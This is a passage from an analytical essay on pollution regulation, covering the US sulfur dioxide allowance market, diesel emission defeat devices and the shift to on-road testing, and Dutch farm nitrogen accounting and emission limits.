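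Smith and Randle also made a practical argument for scrubbers. Low-sulfur coal typically cost 20 percent more than high-sulfur coal, so a plant that relied on it could save money by secretly burning the cheaper kind, and inspectors who tested coal samples might not notice. Once a utility has built a scrubber, it has already paid most of the cost. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated that a scrubber added about 101 cents to the cost of each million Btu, of which 73 cents was for building it, so an owner who switched it off would save only 28 cents. This is a good reason to prescribe a device when nobody can monitor the chimney's emissions closely, but a weaker one once a meter is installed there. Smith and Randle themselves preferred continuous monitors to coal samples.

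### The 1990 cap and the meters that enforced it

During the 1980s, members of Congress proposed acid rain bills that would have forced old plants to install scrubbers or meet the 1.2-pound limit, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $7 billion a year. Utilities and eastern coal interests blocked them. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead capped the industry's total emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The program covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and almost all the others from 2000.

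The government gave each existing unit a yearly number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulfur dioxide emissions. From 2000 it calculated the number by multiplying 1.2 pounds per million Btu by the heat the unit had used in an average year between 1985 and 1987. A unit that had used 20 trillion Btu, for example, received 12,000 allowances. If it emitted 15,000 tons, it needed 3,000 more, and if it emitted 9,000 tons, it could sell 3,000 or save them for a later year. New plants received none and had to buy them, so building one did not raise the total number of allowances.

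Plants had to fit every chimney with a monitor that recorded data at least every fifteen minutes and showed whether it was working. These monitors measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the smoke and how fast the smoke is flowing, which together give the quantity emitted. The equipment cost almost $1 million per chimney. Swift notes that some experts thought plants could calculate emissions from the coal's sulfur content about as accurately and far more cheaply, but regulators rarely allowed it.

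At the end of each year, companies had two months to buy any allowances they lacked. Any company still short after that paid an automatic fine of $2,000 for every excess ton, many times the price of an allowance, and lost allowances from the following year. Swift reports that every company complied in each of the program's first five years.

Utilities emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990. In 2002 the plants in the program emitted about 10.2 million, according to an earlier version of the study by Chan and colleagues. That was above the cap, partly because companies were using allowances they had saved earlier by emitting less than the law allowed. The program cut far more than the earlier rules could have, because those rules had worked on the new plants they covered but did not cover the old plants, which emitted most of the pollution. In 2002, units covered by the 1971 and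 1979 rules produced about 41 percent of the heat from coal in the program but only 23 percent of the sulfur dioxide from coal.

The 1990 law also shows how a cap differs from a limit per unit of heat, which Congress kept for nitrogen oxides, another cause of acid rain. Between 1990 and 1999, plants ran 28 percent more and their nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 3 percent. They emitted less per unit of heat, but total emissions never fell as far below the 1980 level as Congress had intended. Under the sulfur cap, a plant that ran more had to cut its emissions elsewhere or buy allowances from a plant that had cut its own.

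Compliance was much cheaper than the industry had feared. In 1991 utilities expected to pay between $300 and $1,000 for an allowance, but at the EPA's first auction in March 1993 the price was $131. Much of this was luck, because railroad deregulation had made western coal cheaper to ship, but utilities could take advantage of it only because the law let them choose how to comply. By 2002, only 80 of the 761 older units that Chan and colleagues studied had scrubbers, and half of those scrubbers dated from before 1988. The rest burned cleaner coal, blended coals or used extra allowances. If Congress had passed one of the scrubber bills, utilities would have had to buy scrubbers for many of these units, though they evidently found them more expensive than the alternatives.

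### What inventors worked on

David Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, found in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) that American inventors filed fewer patents for controlling sulfur dioxide after 1990 than in the early 1980s. This went against economists' expectation that a market in pollution rights would encourage more invention than a mandatory device. The scrubber requirement had guaranteed a market for scrubbers, while the cap let many plants do without them.

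But the kind of invention changed. A scrubber that was cheaper to run saved a plant money under either rule, and the cap also rewarded the plant for removing more sulfur dioxide. Suppose a plant's coal would give off 100,000 tons of the gas a year untreated. Removing 95 percent instead of 90 would have earned the plant nothing under the 1979 rule, but under the cap it would have freed 5,000 allowances a year, worth $750,000 at $150 each.

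Popp matched patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers installed between the early 1970s and 1997. For each scrubber, he estimated how much relevant knowledge existed when it went into service. He gave each patent a weight that rose as the idea spread, peaked after about four years and declined as newer ideas replaced it. He tested whether more knowledge was associated with higher sulfur dioxide removal or lower running costs, controlling for the price of clean coal and the rules each plant faced.

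Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much gas they removed. Patents from the 1990s also made them cheaper to run, and one year's worth raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.03 or less for a year's worth from either earlier period. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 44 percent removed exactly the required 90 percent of the gas, and only 17 percent removed more. Of those that started up in the 1990s and were not subject to the earlier rules, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

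The result also held when Popp assumed that patents took 17 years to have their greatest effect, which allows for the older inventions having been slow to spread. A more serious limitation is that the last group contains only 26 scrubbers. Utilities no longer had to install one, so those that did may have been the ones that gained most from high removal. Congress had also set aside bonus allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, a concession to the high-sulfur coal states, so the market was not the only incentive. The study is still good evidence that requiring a percentage can leave nobody trying to exceed it.

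### What trading saved

Before the program was fully running, economists predicted that trading would save between $784 million and $1.9 billion a year compared with a uniform limit. But one of the research teams that made these predictions later estimated that compliance in 1995 and 1996 had cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform limit. Many companies had built scrubbers because they expected high allowance prices, and few bought allowances from other companies.

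Chan and colleagues studied 2002, when nearly all plants were in the program. They estimated how owners weighed costs from the choices the owners had made about coal and scrubbers at 761 older units, then predicted what the same units would have done under a uniform limit that produced the same total emissions. They estimated that trading cost $200 million a year less, in 1995 dollars. They regard this as a minimum because it leaves out the value of saving allowances for later and because the limit used for comparison was looser than the program's eventual goal.

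The $200 million covers only the saving from trading, one of the two savings in the earlier example of plants A and B. Chan and colleagues compared trading with a uniform limit that already let plants choose their method, so the figure does not include what plants saved by being free to avoid scrubbers. The best evidence for that saving is indirect. Most older plants chose something other than scrubbers when they could. Together with Popp's findings, this makes a good case for leaving the method open when a meter can record the result hour by hour, but a much weaker case where no such meter exists.

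### Where the pollution went

An allowance permitted its holder to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide anywhere in the country, however many people lived downwind. The older units in the study emitted about 7 million tons in 2002, although they had received allowances for only 5 million that year. They had bought allowances for about two-thirds of the difference from other units. The sellers were more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and the buyers were in the Midwest and the East.

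Chan and colleagues estimated how trading affected health by comparing actual emissions with a scenario in which every unit in the program emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including any it had saved. Their model traced each plant's emissions to the fine particles people breathe and the resulting deaths, which they valued at $6 million each. The damage was $2.1 billion higher with trading, a difference equal to about 1.8 percent of the total damage from the plants' emissions. National emissions stayed within the legal limit, but trading shifted some of them to places where they did more harm.

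Subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million saved would not show that trading failed, because the first figure covers every unit in the program and the second only 761. For those 761 units, health damage was $170 million lower with trading than it would have been under a uniform limit. The program as a whole did far more good than the relocation did harm. The EPA estimated the health benefits of the program's sulfur cuts at $10 billion a year in the first phase alone.

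Emissions trading does not always move pollution toward the people least able to avoid it. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) describes a review of decades of research that found only limited evidence of local concentrations of pollution or unequal effects. Firms in one much-criticized Southern California program cut emissions by 20 percent compared with firms outside it. Every group there got cleaner air, though Black residents gained more than white residents and Hispanic residents gained less.

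A regulator could correct for location by requiring a plant upwind of a large city to hold more than one allowance for each ton. Setting the right number would require estimating the harm from each plant's emissions, the kind of calculation that had proved too difficult for the early river standards. By 2002 economists had models they could use to attempt it for air, but the 1990 law counted every ton the same. The law kept the ambient standards in force, so buying allowances did not entitle a plant to push sulfur dioxide in the surrounding air above the limit. In 2003 the EPA proposed a tighter cap for the eastern states, 57 percent below the old one. A federal court later found the agency's system of regional caps fundamentally flawed, and the agency replaced it with a rule aimed at pollution that crosses state borders.

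## Car emission tests and the Volkswagen fraud

The limit on a car's exhaust is a performance standard. A car can't carry the kind of million-dollar monitor that a power plant can have on its chimney, so regulators have tested a few examples of each new model in a laboratory before letting the manufacturer sell it.

During the test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds and stops. Instruments collect the exhaust, and technicians divide the weight of each pollutant by the distance driven to get a figure in grams per mile or kilometer. If the figures are below the limits, the authorities approve the model. The most troublesome pollutants in diesel cars have been nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. Europe cut its limit for them in stages from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometer, according to the Joint Research Centre's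 *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's scientific service.

A fixed test cycle treats every model alike, but manufacturers also know in advance which few minutes of driving will count. Suppose one car emits 60 milligrams per kilometer in the laboratory and 70 on the road, while another emits 60 in the laboratory and 900 on the road. Both comply with a limit of 80 if the limit applies only to the test, even though the test result is only a proxy for pollution on the road. British owners sued manufacturers over diesel cars built between 2012 and 2017, and the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) records that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the limits outside the test.

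Manufacturers also had a reason to run emission controls no harder than the test required, even if cars then emitted more on the road. Controlling nitrogen oxides can increase fuel use or reduce engine power, and some systems use a fluid that the owner has to keep refilling. American and European lawmakers tried to prevent the worst of this by banning defeat devices, which are features that make a product perform better during an official test than in use.

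### The truck engines of the 1990s

In 1998 seven companies that made 95 percent of America's heavy diesel engines settled charges that they had put defeat devices in 1.3 million of them. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA ANNOUNCE ONE BILLION DOLLAR SETTLEMENT WITH DIESEL ENGINE INDUSTRY* (1998) describes engines that met the limit during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much nitrogen oxide on the highway. Each engine's computer tracked time, speed and temperature, and when conditions no longer resembled the test, it adjusted the engine to save fuel and respond faster.

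The department estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or 6 percent of all nitrogen oxides from American vehicles and industry. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The companies paid a civil penalty of $83.4 million and agreed to spend over $1 billion in total, mostly on cleaner engines.

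The companies also denied having cheated. They complained in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the EPA had known for years how their engine computers worked and had approved the test procedure. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's vehicle office, replied that the agency found out only in 1997, when one company's engine failed a test and her staff examined it more closely. Around the same time, her staff began using "rovers", devices that measure a truck's exhaust as it drives. The companies settled, so no court decided who was right.

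The EPA rule *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required manufacturers to measure exhaust from heavy diesel vehicles with portable equipment while the vehicles were in use, starting with the 2007 model year, but it did not cover cars.

### How a small study exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device in the 2009 model year. The device was software that switched the emission controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test and weakened them in normal driving. A car's computer can easily detect a test because the speeds follow a published schedule and nobody turns the steering wheel.

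The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The grant was about $69,000, according to later slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers put portable instruments in each car and drove it along five routes in California that covered cities, highways and hills.

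Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported road tests of three diesel cars in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, yet both passed the official test cycle in California's laboratory, at roughly half the limit or less. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the engineers had warmed them up before the road tests. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit, so a diesel car could meet the limit on most of these roads.

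Emissions also varied with driving conditions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, the second car averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The university's news service later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

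In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had defeat devices. Those with 2-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3-liter engines up to nine times. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, and by July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

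### Fraud and tuning to the test

Other manufacturers' diesel cars also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Roadside measurements across Europe show that nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars rose for a long time even as the limits tightened (TU Dresden, 2025). The ICCT reviewed 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions. It judged emissions "suspicious", meaning high enough to suggest a defeat device, in 85 percent of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77 percent of tests on Euro 6 cars approved before on-road testing began.

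High emissions alone do not prove fraud. Many diesel cars had a "temperature window", software that reduces exhaust recirculation in cold weather. Recirculation sends some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers nitrogen oxide emissions. If the software reduces it when it is colder than 10 degrees Celsius, the car can pass a laboratory test at 23 degrees but pollute more on a winter morning. Unlike Volkswagen's original software, a temperature window can work without detecting a test. Manufacturers defended such settings as a way to keep the engine from clogging and aging.

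Courts disagree about whether this is legal. In 2022 the European Union's top court ruled that temperatures below 15 degrees are normal in the EU. It also held that a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving is illegal, even if it prevents dangerous engine damage (Insurance Journal, 2022). In August 2025 the court added that a manufacturer is liable even if officials approved the model, and that approval does not necessarily mean anyone in government has confirmed that the device is lawful (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025).

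London's High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million people. Judge Sara Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. She rejected most of the allegations about 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. Only one Mercedes device, which the company had removed in a 2015 update, and one Peugeot-Citroën fuel-injection strategy met her definition. Under a broader definition, she would have found defeat devices in cars from all these manufacturers.

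The judge declined to follow the 2022 European ruling because she thought it rested on a factual error, according to *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance. Software that is illegal in Germany may therefore count as lawful tuning in England. In October she refused permission to appeal, so the claimants would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). In the hearings on damages, Mercedes has argued that it owes customers nothing because they lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

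The London trial also showed that tuning is hard to police by examining software. The High Court found that desktop analysis would usually not prove that a setting had weakened the emission controls. Road and laboratory tests were also hard to interpret, and no method of isolating one setting's effect was entirely satisfactory.

### Moving the test onto the road

A regulator who measures cars' emissions on ordinary roads does not have to prove the purpose of their software. The European Commission began studying on-road testing in 2007, and since September 2017 new models have had to pass both an on-road test and a more realistic laboratory test. Testers mount a portable emissions measurement system on the car and drive it in traffic, within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style.

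Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, and conditions vary from trip to trip. Regulators therefore set the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a tolerance, called a "conformity factor". The factors for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars are as follows.

| Stage of the European rules | Laboratory limit (mg/km) | Factor | On-road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6b, from 2014 | 80 | No on-road test | None |
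| Euro 6d-TEMP, from 2017 | 80 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d, from 2020 | 80 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e, from 2023 | 80 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor let a car emit more than twice as much on the road as in the laboratory. As the instruments improved, regulators had less reason to allow such a large difference.

A manufacturer could still prepare a clean prototype for approval and sell dirtier cars. A 2018 regulation therefore requires EU governments and the Commission to test cars already in use and check them for defeat devices. The Commission has carried out its own checks since September 2020. In the United States, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices.

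The Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road between 2015 and early 2023. Diesel cars approved before the on-road test emitted up to several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, many times the limit. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their on-road limits. But the Centre had helped develop the test. It also drove these cars within the conditions set by the rules, so the results provide little evidence of how much they emit outside those conditions.

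Better evidence comes from *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed vehicles in Slovenian traffic and sampled their exhaust from the car behind, usually for about a minute and a half. They used the carbon dioxide in each sample to estimate roughly how much fuel the vehicle had burned, and its license plate to look up the standard under which it had been approved. Because the measurement changed nothing in the vehicle being followed, its software could not detect it. Diesel cars approved with on-road testing emitted 86 percent less nitrogen oxide than Euro 6b diesel cars approved without it.

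Median emissions from diesel cars as a whole fell more slowly, from 12.6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel in 2017 to 8.9 in 2023, because many older cars were still in use. *Detected or not* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) examined whether emissions from the newest diesels in Britain had become too low for roadside sensors to measure reliably. The ICCT still finds that some diesel vehicles certified to the strictest standards emit two to four times the limit. Some truck operators also defeat their emission controls to avoid the cost of refilling the cleaning fluid, by installing a device that falsely signals to the engine that the system is working.

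### A bad standard or a bad test?

Coglianese used Volkswagen as his main example when he warned that performance standards depend on monitoring. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), he and Nash wrote that the freedom to choose a method "facilitates, if not invites" inventions that pass the test while defeating its purpose. An obvious reply is that regulators simply chose a bad test and checked too little afterward.

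The European results strongly support the reply. Between Euro 6b and Euro 6d, the laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams and manufacturers remained free to choose their methods. The main change was in how regulators checked emissions, and emissions on the road fell by more than half. Lawsuits, bad publicity and cities' threats to ban diesel cars came at about the same time and may have caused some of the fall.

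European trucks and buses had to pass on-road emission tests before cars did. CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) reported an ICCT finding from before cars faced these tests that modern diesel cars emitted more than twice as much nitrogen oxide as modern trucks. The ICCT attributed much of the difference to how Europe regulated the two. The laboratory test cycle for trucks had also improved, so on-road testing may not be the only cause.

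Coglianese's warning still applies because regulators did not act on what they had learned. The EPA knew in 1998 that engine makers could program an engine to pass a laboratory test and still pollute on the highway, but it did not accuse Volkswagen of the same trick until 2015, after outsiders had tested the cars on the road. Large penalties did not solve the problem either. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 case, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in some of its engines, a record under the Clean Air Act, according to Local News Matters.

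Even so, Volkswagen would be a poor argument for replacing the limit on exhaust with a design standard. The high-emitting cars in the West Virginia study already had the right equipment. One had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides, and the other had a system that breaks them down with urea. Each car would have met a rule requiring its device, and an inspector would have found the device in place. A power plant saves little by switching off its scrubber, but a carmaker can use software to weaken a car's controls at almost no cost, which saves fuel or urea on every trip. Under either kind of rule, someone would have had to measure the exhaust on the road to discover the fraud.

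## Dutch rules on farm nitrogen

The Netherlands has tried both design and performance standards on its farms. From 1998 to 2005 it charged farmers for their nutrient surplus and let them decide how to reduce it. In 2006 it returned to limiting how much manure and fertilizer they could spread, and in June 2026 it announced limits on what each farm may emit from 2035. Officials can't measure a farm's losses at a single outlet, so they have had to calculate them from things that can be weighed, sampled or counted.

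*The Dutch Approach to the Implementation of the Nitrate Directive* (Wright and Mallia, 2008) describes the Netherlands as having the most intensive livestock farming in Europe. The country had 2.95 million pigs in 1960 and over 11 million in 1984, mostly in the south and east on farms with little land. Nitrate from manure washes through the sandy soil there into the groundwater that supplies much of the country's drinking water. Livestock farms also give off ammonia, which drifts through the air and settles on heaths and forests, but the rules on nitrate came first.

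In 1991 the European Union adopted the Nitrates Directive, which prescribes both a result and a method. It aims to keep nitrate in groundwater below 50 milligrams per liter, an ambient standard. It also limits the manure a farm may spread each year to 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Grass grows for much of the year in the Netherlands, and many Dutch farmers spread more manure than that. The Dutch government argued that clean groundwater was the goal and the manure limit was only one way to reach it, so it designed its own system.

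### The balance at the farm gate

The system, called MINAS, required farmers to calculate their surplus of nitrogen and phosphorus each year from records of what entered and left the farm. Some loss is unavoidable, so the government permitted a surplus for each hectare and charged a levy on every kilogram above it. The permitted surplus depended on the crop and the soil, and the government lowered it over time. These were the permitted nitrogen surpluses in kilograms per hectare.

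| Year | Crops on clay or peat | Crops on dry sand | Grass on other soils | Grass on dry sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 175 | 175 | 300 | 300 |
| 2001 | 150 | 125 | 250 | 250 |
| 2002 | 150 | 100 | 220 | 190 |
| 2003 | 100 | 60 | 180 | 140 |

Suppose in 2003 a dairy farm has 40 hectares of grassland on dry sand. The first column below shows its true nitrogen balance. The second shows the balance if the laboratory underestimates the nitrogen in the manure the farm sent away.

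| Kilograms of nitrogen per hectare | True | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| In: feed and fertilizer | 300 | 300 |
| Out: milk and meat | 70 | 70 |
| Out: exported manure | 60 | 50 |
| Surplus | 170 | 180 |
| Permitted surplus | 140 | 140 |
| Excess | 30 | 40 |
| Levy on 40 hectares at €2.53 per kilogram | €3,036 | €4,048 |

The farm owes €3,036 for the 1,200 kilograms of nitrogen it actually lost above the limit. The error of 10 kilograms per hectare adds €1,012 to that amount, although no more nitrogen has leaked into the ground.

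A fertilizer tax would have been much simpler than MINAS, but farmers could have avoided it by spreading more manure, and it would not have rewarded anyone for wasting less. Under MINAS a farmer could buy less fertilizer, change the cows' feed, keep fewer animals or send manure elsewhere. As with any tax on pollution, economists expected the farms with the cheapest options to cut the most.

### What the accounts achieved

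On dairy farms, MINAS worked much as the economists had hoped. According to *Economic and environmental effects of the manure policy in the Netherlands* (2004), it reduced the farms' nitrogen surplus by about 50 kilograms per hectare at little or no cost. On the 40-hectare farm in the example, the reduction would be 2,000 kilograms a year. A farmer who has been using more fertilizer than the grass can absorb saves money by buying less.

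The groundwater improved less than the accounts did. The same evaluation found only a small decrease in nitrate in the upper groundwater and no other visible effect on the environment. However, *Mineralen beter geregeld* (2004), the official review of the manure law by the national institute for public health and the environment (RIVM), described the fall in nitrate as substantial. It also found that nitrate remained above 50 milligrams per liter on soils that leak easily, and that surpluses there would have to fall further, by several tens of kilograms per hectare.

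RIVM also found that farmers had largely met the limits on their surpluses by then. Part of the problem was therefore that the limits were too loose to protect groundwater under the most vulnerable soils. Similarly, farmers had cut their phosphorus surplus by 30 percent since 1997, but phosphorus was still building up in the soil, and the amount reaching ditches and streams had not fallen.

### How measurement errors became tax bills

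The largest output of a livestock farm with little land is manure, which is also the hardest to measure. A truck driver took a sample from each load and sent it to a laboratory. Slurry is a mixture of liquid and solids that settle, so a small sample may not represent the truckload. Wright and Mallia collected several studies of the errors:

- Samples taken while the truck was loading had a random error of 16.1 percent for phosphorus. Sampling during unloading reduced it to 7.1 percent.
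- When researchers sent the same well-mixed pig manure to nine laboratories, the results differed by up to 26 percent.
- Phosphorus sank to the bottom of the pit under the barn and often stayed there when the farmer emptied it. The accounts treated it as lost to the environment.
- The official figures for the nutrients in a live pig left out its stomach contents and the droppings it produced on the truck.

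Random errors should even out over many loads, but consistent errors add up. They hurt pig farms most because the permitted surplus depended on land, and an average farm fattening about 1,000 pigs had only 5.2 hectares. On dry sand in 2003, such a farm could lose 312 kilograms of nitrogen a year without paying the levy. If it exported manure containing 10,000 kilograms of nitrogen and the laboratory's figure was 5 percent too low, 500 kilograms would seem to have been lost, more than the farm's whole allowance. The problem was worse for phosphorus, because its allowance was smaller and the levy rose to €20.60 per kilogram.

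The government also made each sampling error more expensive. The nitrogen levy had started at €0.68 per kilogram. Farmers could pay that and go on polluting, and the European Commission thought it too low to change their behavior. In 2002 the government raised the levy to between €2.53 and €5.07, high enough for a sampling error to leave a farmer with a large debt. The 400-kilogram error in the example would have cost the dairy farmer €272 at the old rate and at least €1,012 after the increase.

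Some pig farmers received unjustified bills of up to about €70,000, and the errors affected roughly half of the country's pig producers to some degree. A radical union of pig farmers paid researchers at Wageningen, the Dutch agricultural university, to investigate. Some farmers then used the results in court, and others refused to pay. Fraud spread as farmers learned the loopholes. In 2002 the office that collected the levies received 11,000 objections and appeals about MINAS, 96 percent of all it handled.

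Wright and Mallia conclude that failure was inevitable. Their study relies mainly on seven interviews, and the only farmer interviewed was vice chairman of the union that had commissioned the research on errors. The farmers had other reasons to be angry. The government had cut their pig quotas, swine fever had broken out and prices were low. Even so, the laboratory comparison is hard to dismiss, and the official evaluators also complained of "ambivalent numbers".

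Dairy farms used the same kind of accounts, but they had more land and could cut their surplus by buying less fertilizer, and invoices showed how much they bought. Their experience suggests that a calculated limit can work if the errors are small compared with the permitted amount, which they often weren't on a pig farm with five hectares.

### The European Court's objection

The European Commission sued the Netherlands in August 2000 for failing to carry out the Nitrates Directive. It objected that farmers could pay the levy instead of meeting the limit. According to information the Commission received from the farming sector, at least 10 percent of farmers surveyed preferred to pay, because the levy was only slightly higher than the cost of having manure taken away.

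The European Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands in case C-322/00, *Commission v. Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2003). It held that the directive required limits on what farmers put on the land, and that limits on nitrogen losses could not replace them. A limit on manure applies when nitrogen enters the soil and can prevent pollution, while a limit on losses applies later in the nitrogen cycle, when any farm that exceeds it has necessarily added to the pollution. The judges thought a levy could not fix this, since a farm that owed it had already polluted. European law also required governments to tackle pollution at its source.

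The Dutch government had replied that the surplus was a good measure of the burden on the environment, and that levies worked better than fines or prosecutions. The ECJ did not settle either question. It decided that the directive required a different type of rule, so it saw no need to ask whether the Dutch limits were too high or the levies too low. It also judged the law as it stood in December 1999, before the government tightened the limits and raised the levies.

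The argument about timing is only partly convincing. A levy announced in advance can prevent pollution just as a fine for spreading too much manure can, by making farmers change what they do beforehand. But a farmer can know how much manure is going on a field before spreading it, whereas the nitrogen surplus becomes clear only when the year's accounts are complete. By then, rain may have washed the nitrogen away.

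### Limits on manure and fertilizer since 2006

The government abolished MINAS in 2006 and replaced it with "use limits", which cap the nitrogen and phosphate a farmer may apply per hectare. One limit covers nitrogen from manure, and another covers manure and artificial fertilizer together. These rules are closer to design standards than MINAS was, because a farmer who stays within them complies whether or not the nitrogen leaks away.

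RIVM expected the new rules to be stricter than MINAS, but not strict enough. It modeled one version of them and projected that about 20 percent of farmland would still exceed the nitrate limit in 2030.

Results up to 2014 were mixed. *Evaluation Manure and Fertilisers Act 2016*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found that nitrate in the water leaching from farmland had fallen significantly since 2006, but that the decline was stalling. Nitrate pollution was worst on the sandy soils of the south, where many of the pigs are kept. Phosphorus in streams and ditches had not fallen significantly. About half of the monitoring points in these waters exceeded the limits for nitrogen and phosphorus, on average by a factor of two. The agency concluded that ten years of use limits had "stabilised the manure problem" but not solved it.

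The change also did not end fraud, and PBL named fighting it as one of the ways to reach the nitrate target. Livestock farms had to send away half of their manure. Dutch farmland could not take it all, and in 2016 over a quarter of the manure had to go elsewhere, for example abroad. A farmer could avoid the cost of removal by reporting that a load had left when it had been spread on a nearby field, and an inspector would have trouble telling afterward how much manure the field had received. A use limit is easier to state than a limit on losses, but enforcing it still depends on records of how much manure went where.

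It is hard to say which system worked better, because nitrate levels fell under both and other policies changed at the same time. One of those policies, in place since the 1980s, restricted livestock numbers through production rights. It was simpler than either system, since officials can count pigs more reliably than they can sample slurry. RIVM judged it very effective because it stopped the largest and healthiest farms from adding animals.

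The directive allows a country to exceed 170 kilograms if it can justify doing so, for example by a long growing season. The Netherlands long had such an exemption. A document from the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, confirms that it has none for 2026, so the limit of 170 kilograms applies in full. Since June 2026, farmers have been allowed to apply up to 80 additional kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from certain fertilizers made by processing manure, subject to conditions.

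### Nitrogen on nature and the permit deadlock

For ammonia, Dutch law set targets for the places where the nitrogen lands. Heaths, bogs and dunes are naturally poor in nutrients, and too much nitrogen lets grasses and nettles crowd out the plants that belong there. For each type of habitat, scientists estimate a "critical deposition value", the amount of nitrogen that can land on it before it risks damage. The law's national targets are ambient standards because they are based on these values.

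Permits for individual projects also depend on deposition. Suppose a protected heath can take 15 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year and already receives 25. A farmer 10 kilometers away wants to build a barn that would add a few grams, far too little to detect there. The authorities may still approve the barn only if they are sure it will not harm the heath, which is already over its limit. *Stikstofwet gepresenteerd* (2026), a report by the Dutch current-affairs program EenVandaag, explains that a business can need a permit even if it deposits very little nitrogen on protected nature.

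For some years the authorities approved such projects by counting on nitrogen cuts they expected later. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, struck down the program that allowed this. Much building and farm expansion stalled. Some farm improvements stalled too, because a farmer who wants a cleaner barn may also need a permit.

The American river standards of 1965 failed in the opposite way, because officials had to prove that a particular factory had spoiled the river. They rarely could, so most factories carried on. In the Netherlands the applicant has to show that a project will do no harm, so the same uncertainty blocks the project. Both countries' laws depended on tracing one source's share of pollution that came from many, and the outcome depended largely on who had the burden of proof.

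### The farm emission limits of June 2026

On 26 June 2026 the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, announced limits on the emissions of each livestock farm. The cabinet's *Verdiepingsbijlage Hoofdlijn 1*, an annex to the plan, gives the annual limits for dairy farms as 0.164 kilograms of ammonia and 92 kilograms of greenhouse gases (in carbon dioxide equivalent) per "phosphate right". A phosphate right allows a dairy farm to produce one kilogram of phosphate a year in its manure, so a farm's rights limit how many cows it can keep. A farm with 4,000 rights, enough for a little under a hundred cows, could emit 656 kilograms of ammonia and 368 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year.

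The limits are technology-based, because the government based them on what barns and management can technically achieve, not on what nature can bear. It did not assume that every farm would use every possible measure, but it expects most dairy farmers to change their herd management and alter their barns extensively. They can choose among measures such as more grazing, lower-protein feed, and removing manure from the barn daily and fermenting it for gas. The limit is a fixed number, not a percentage cut, so farmers who have already reduced their emissions keep the benefit. The greenhouse gas limit is somewhat looser because fewer techniques are available.

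Farmers will not face penalties under the limits until 2035. The government does not think it can enforce a limit on individual farms by 2030, so it will publish a target figure for that year instead. The cabinet explains that rules prescribing methods remain necessary until officials can establish each farm's emissions reliably and transparently.

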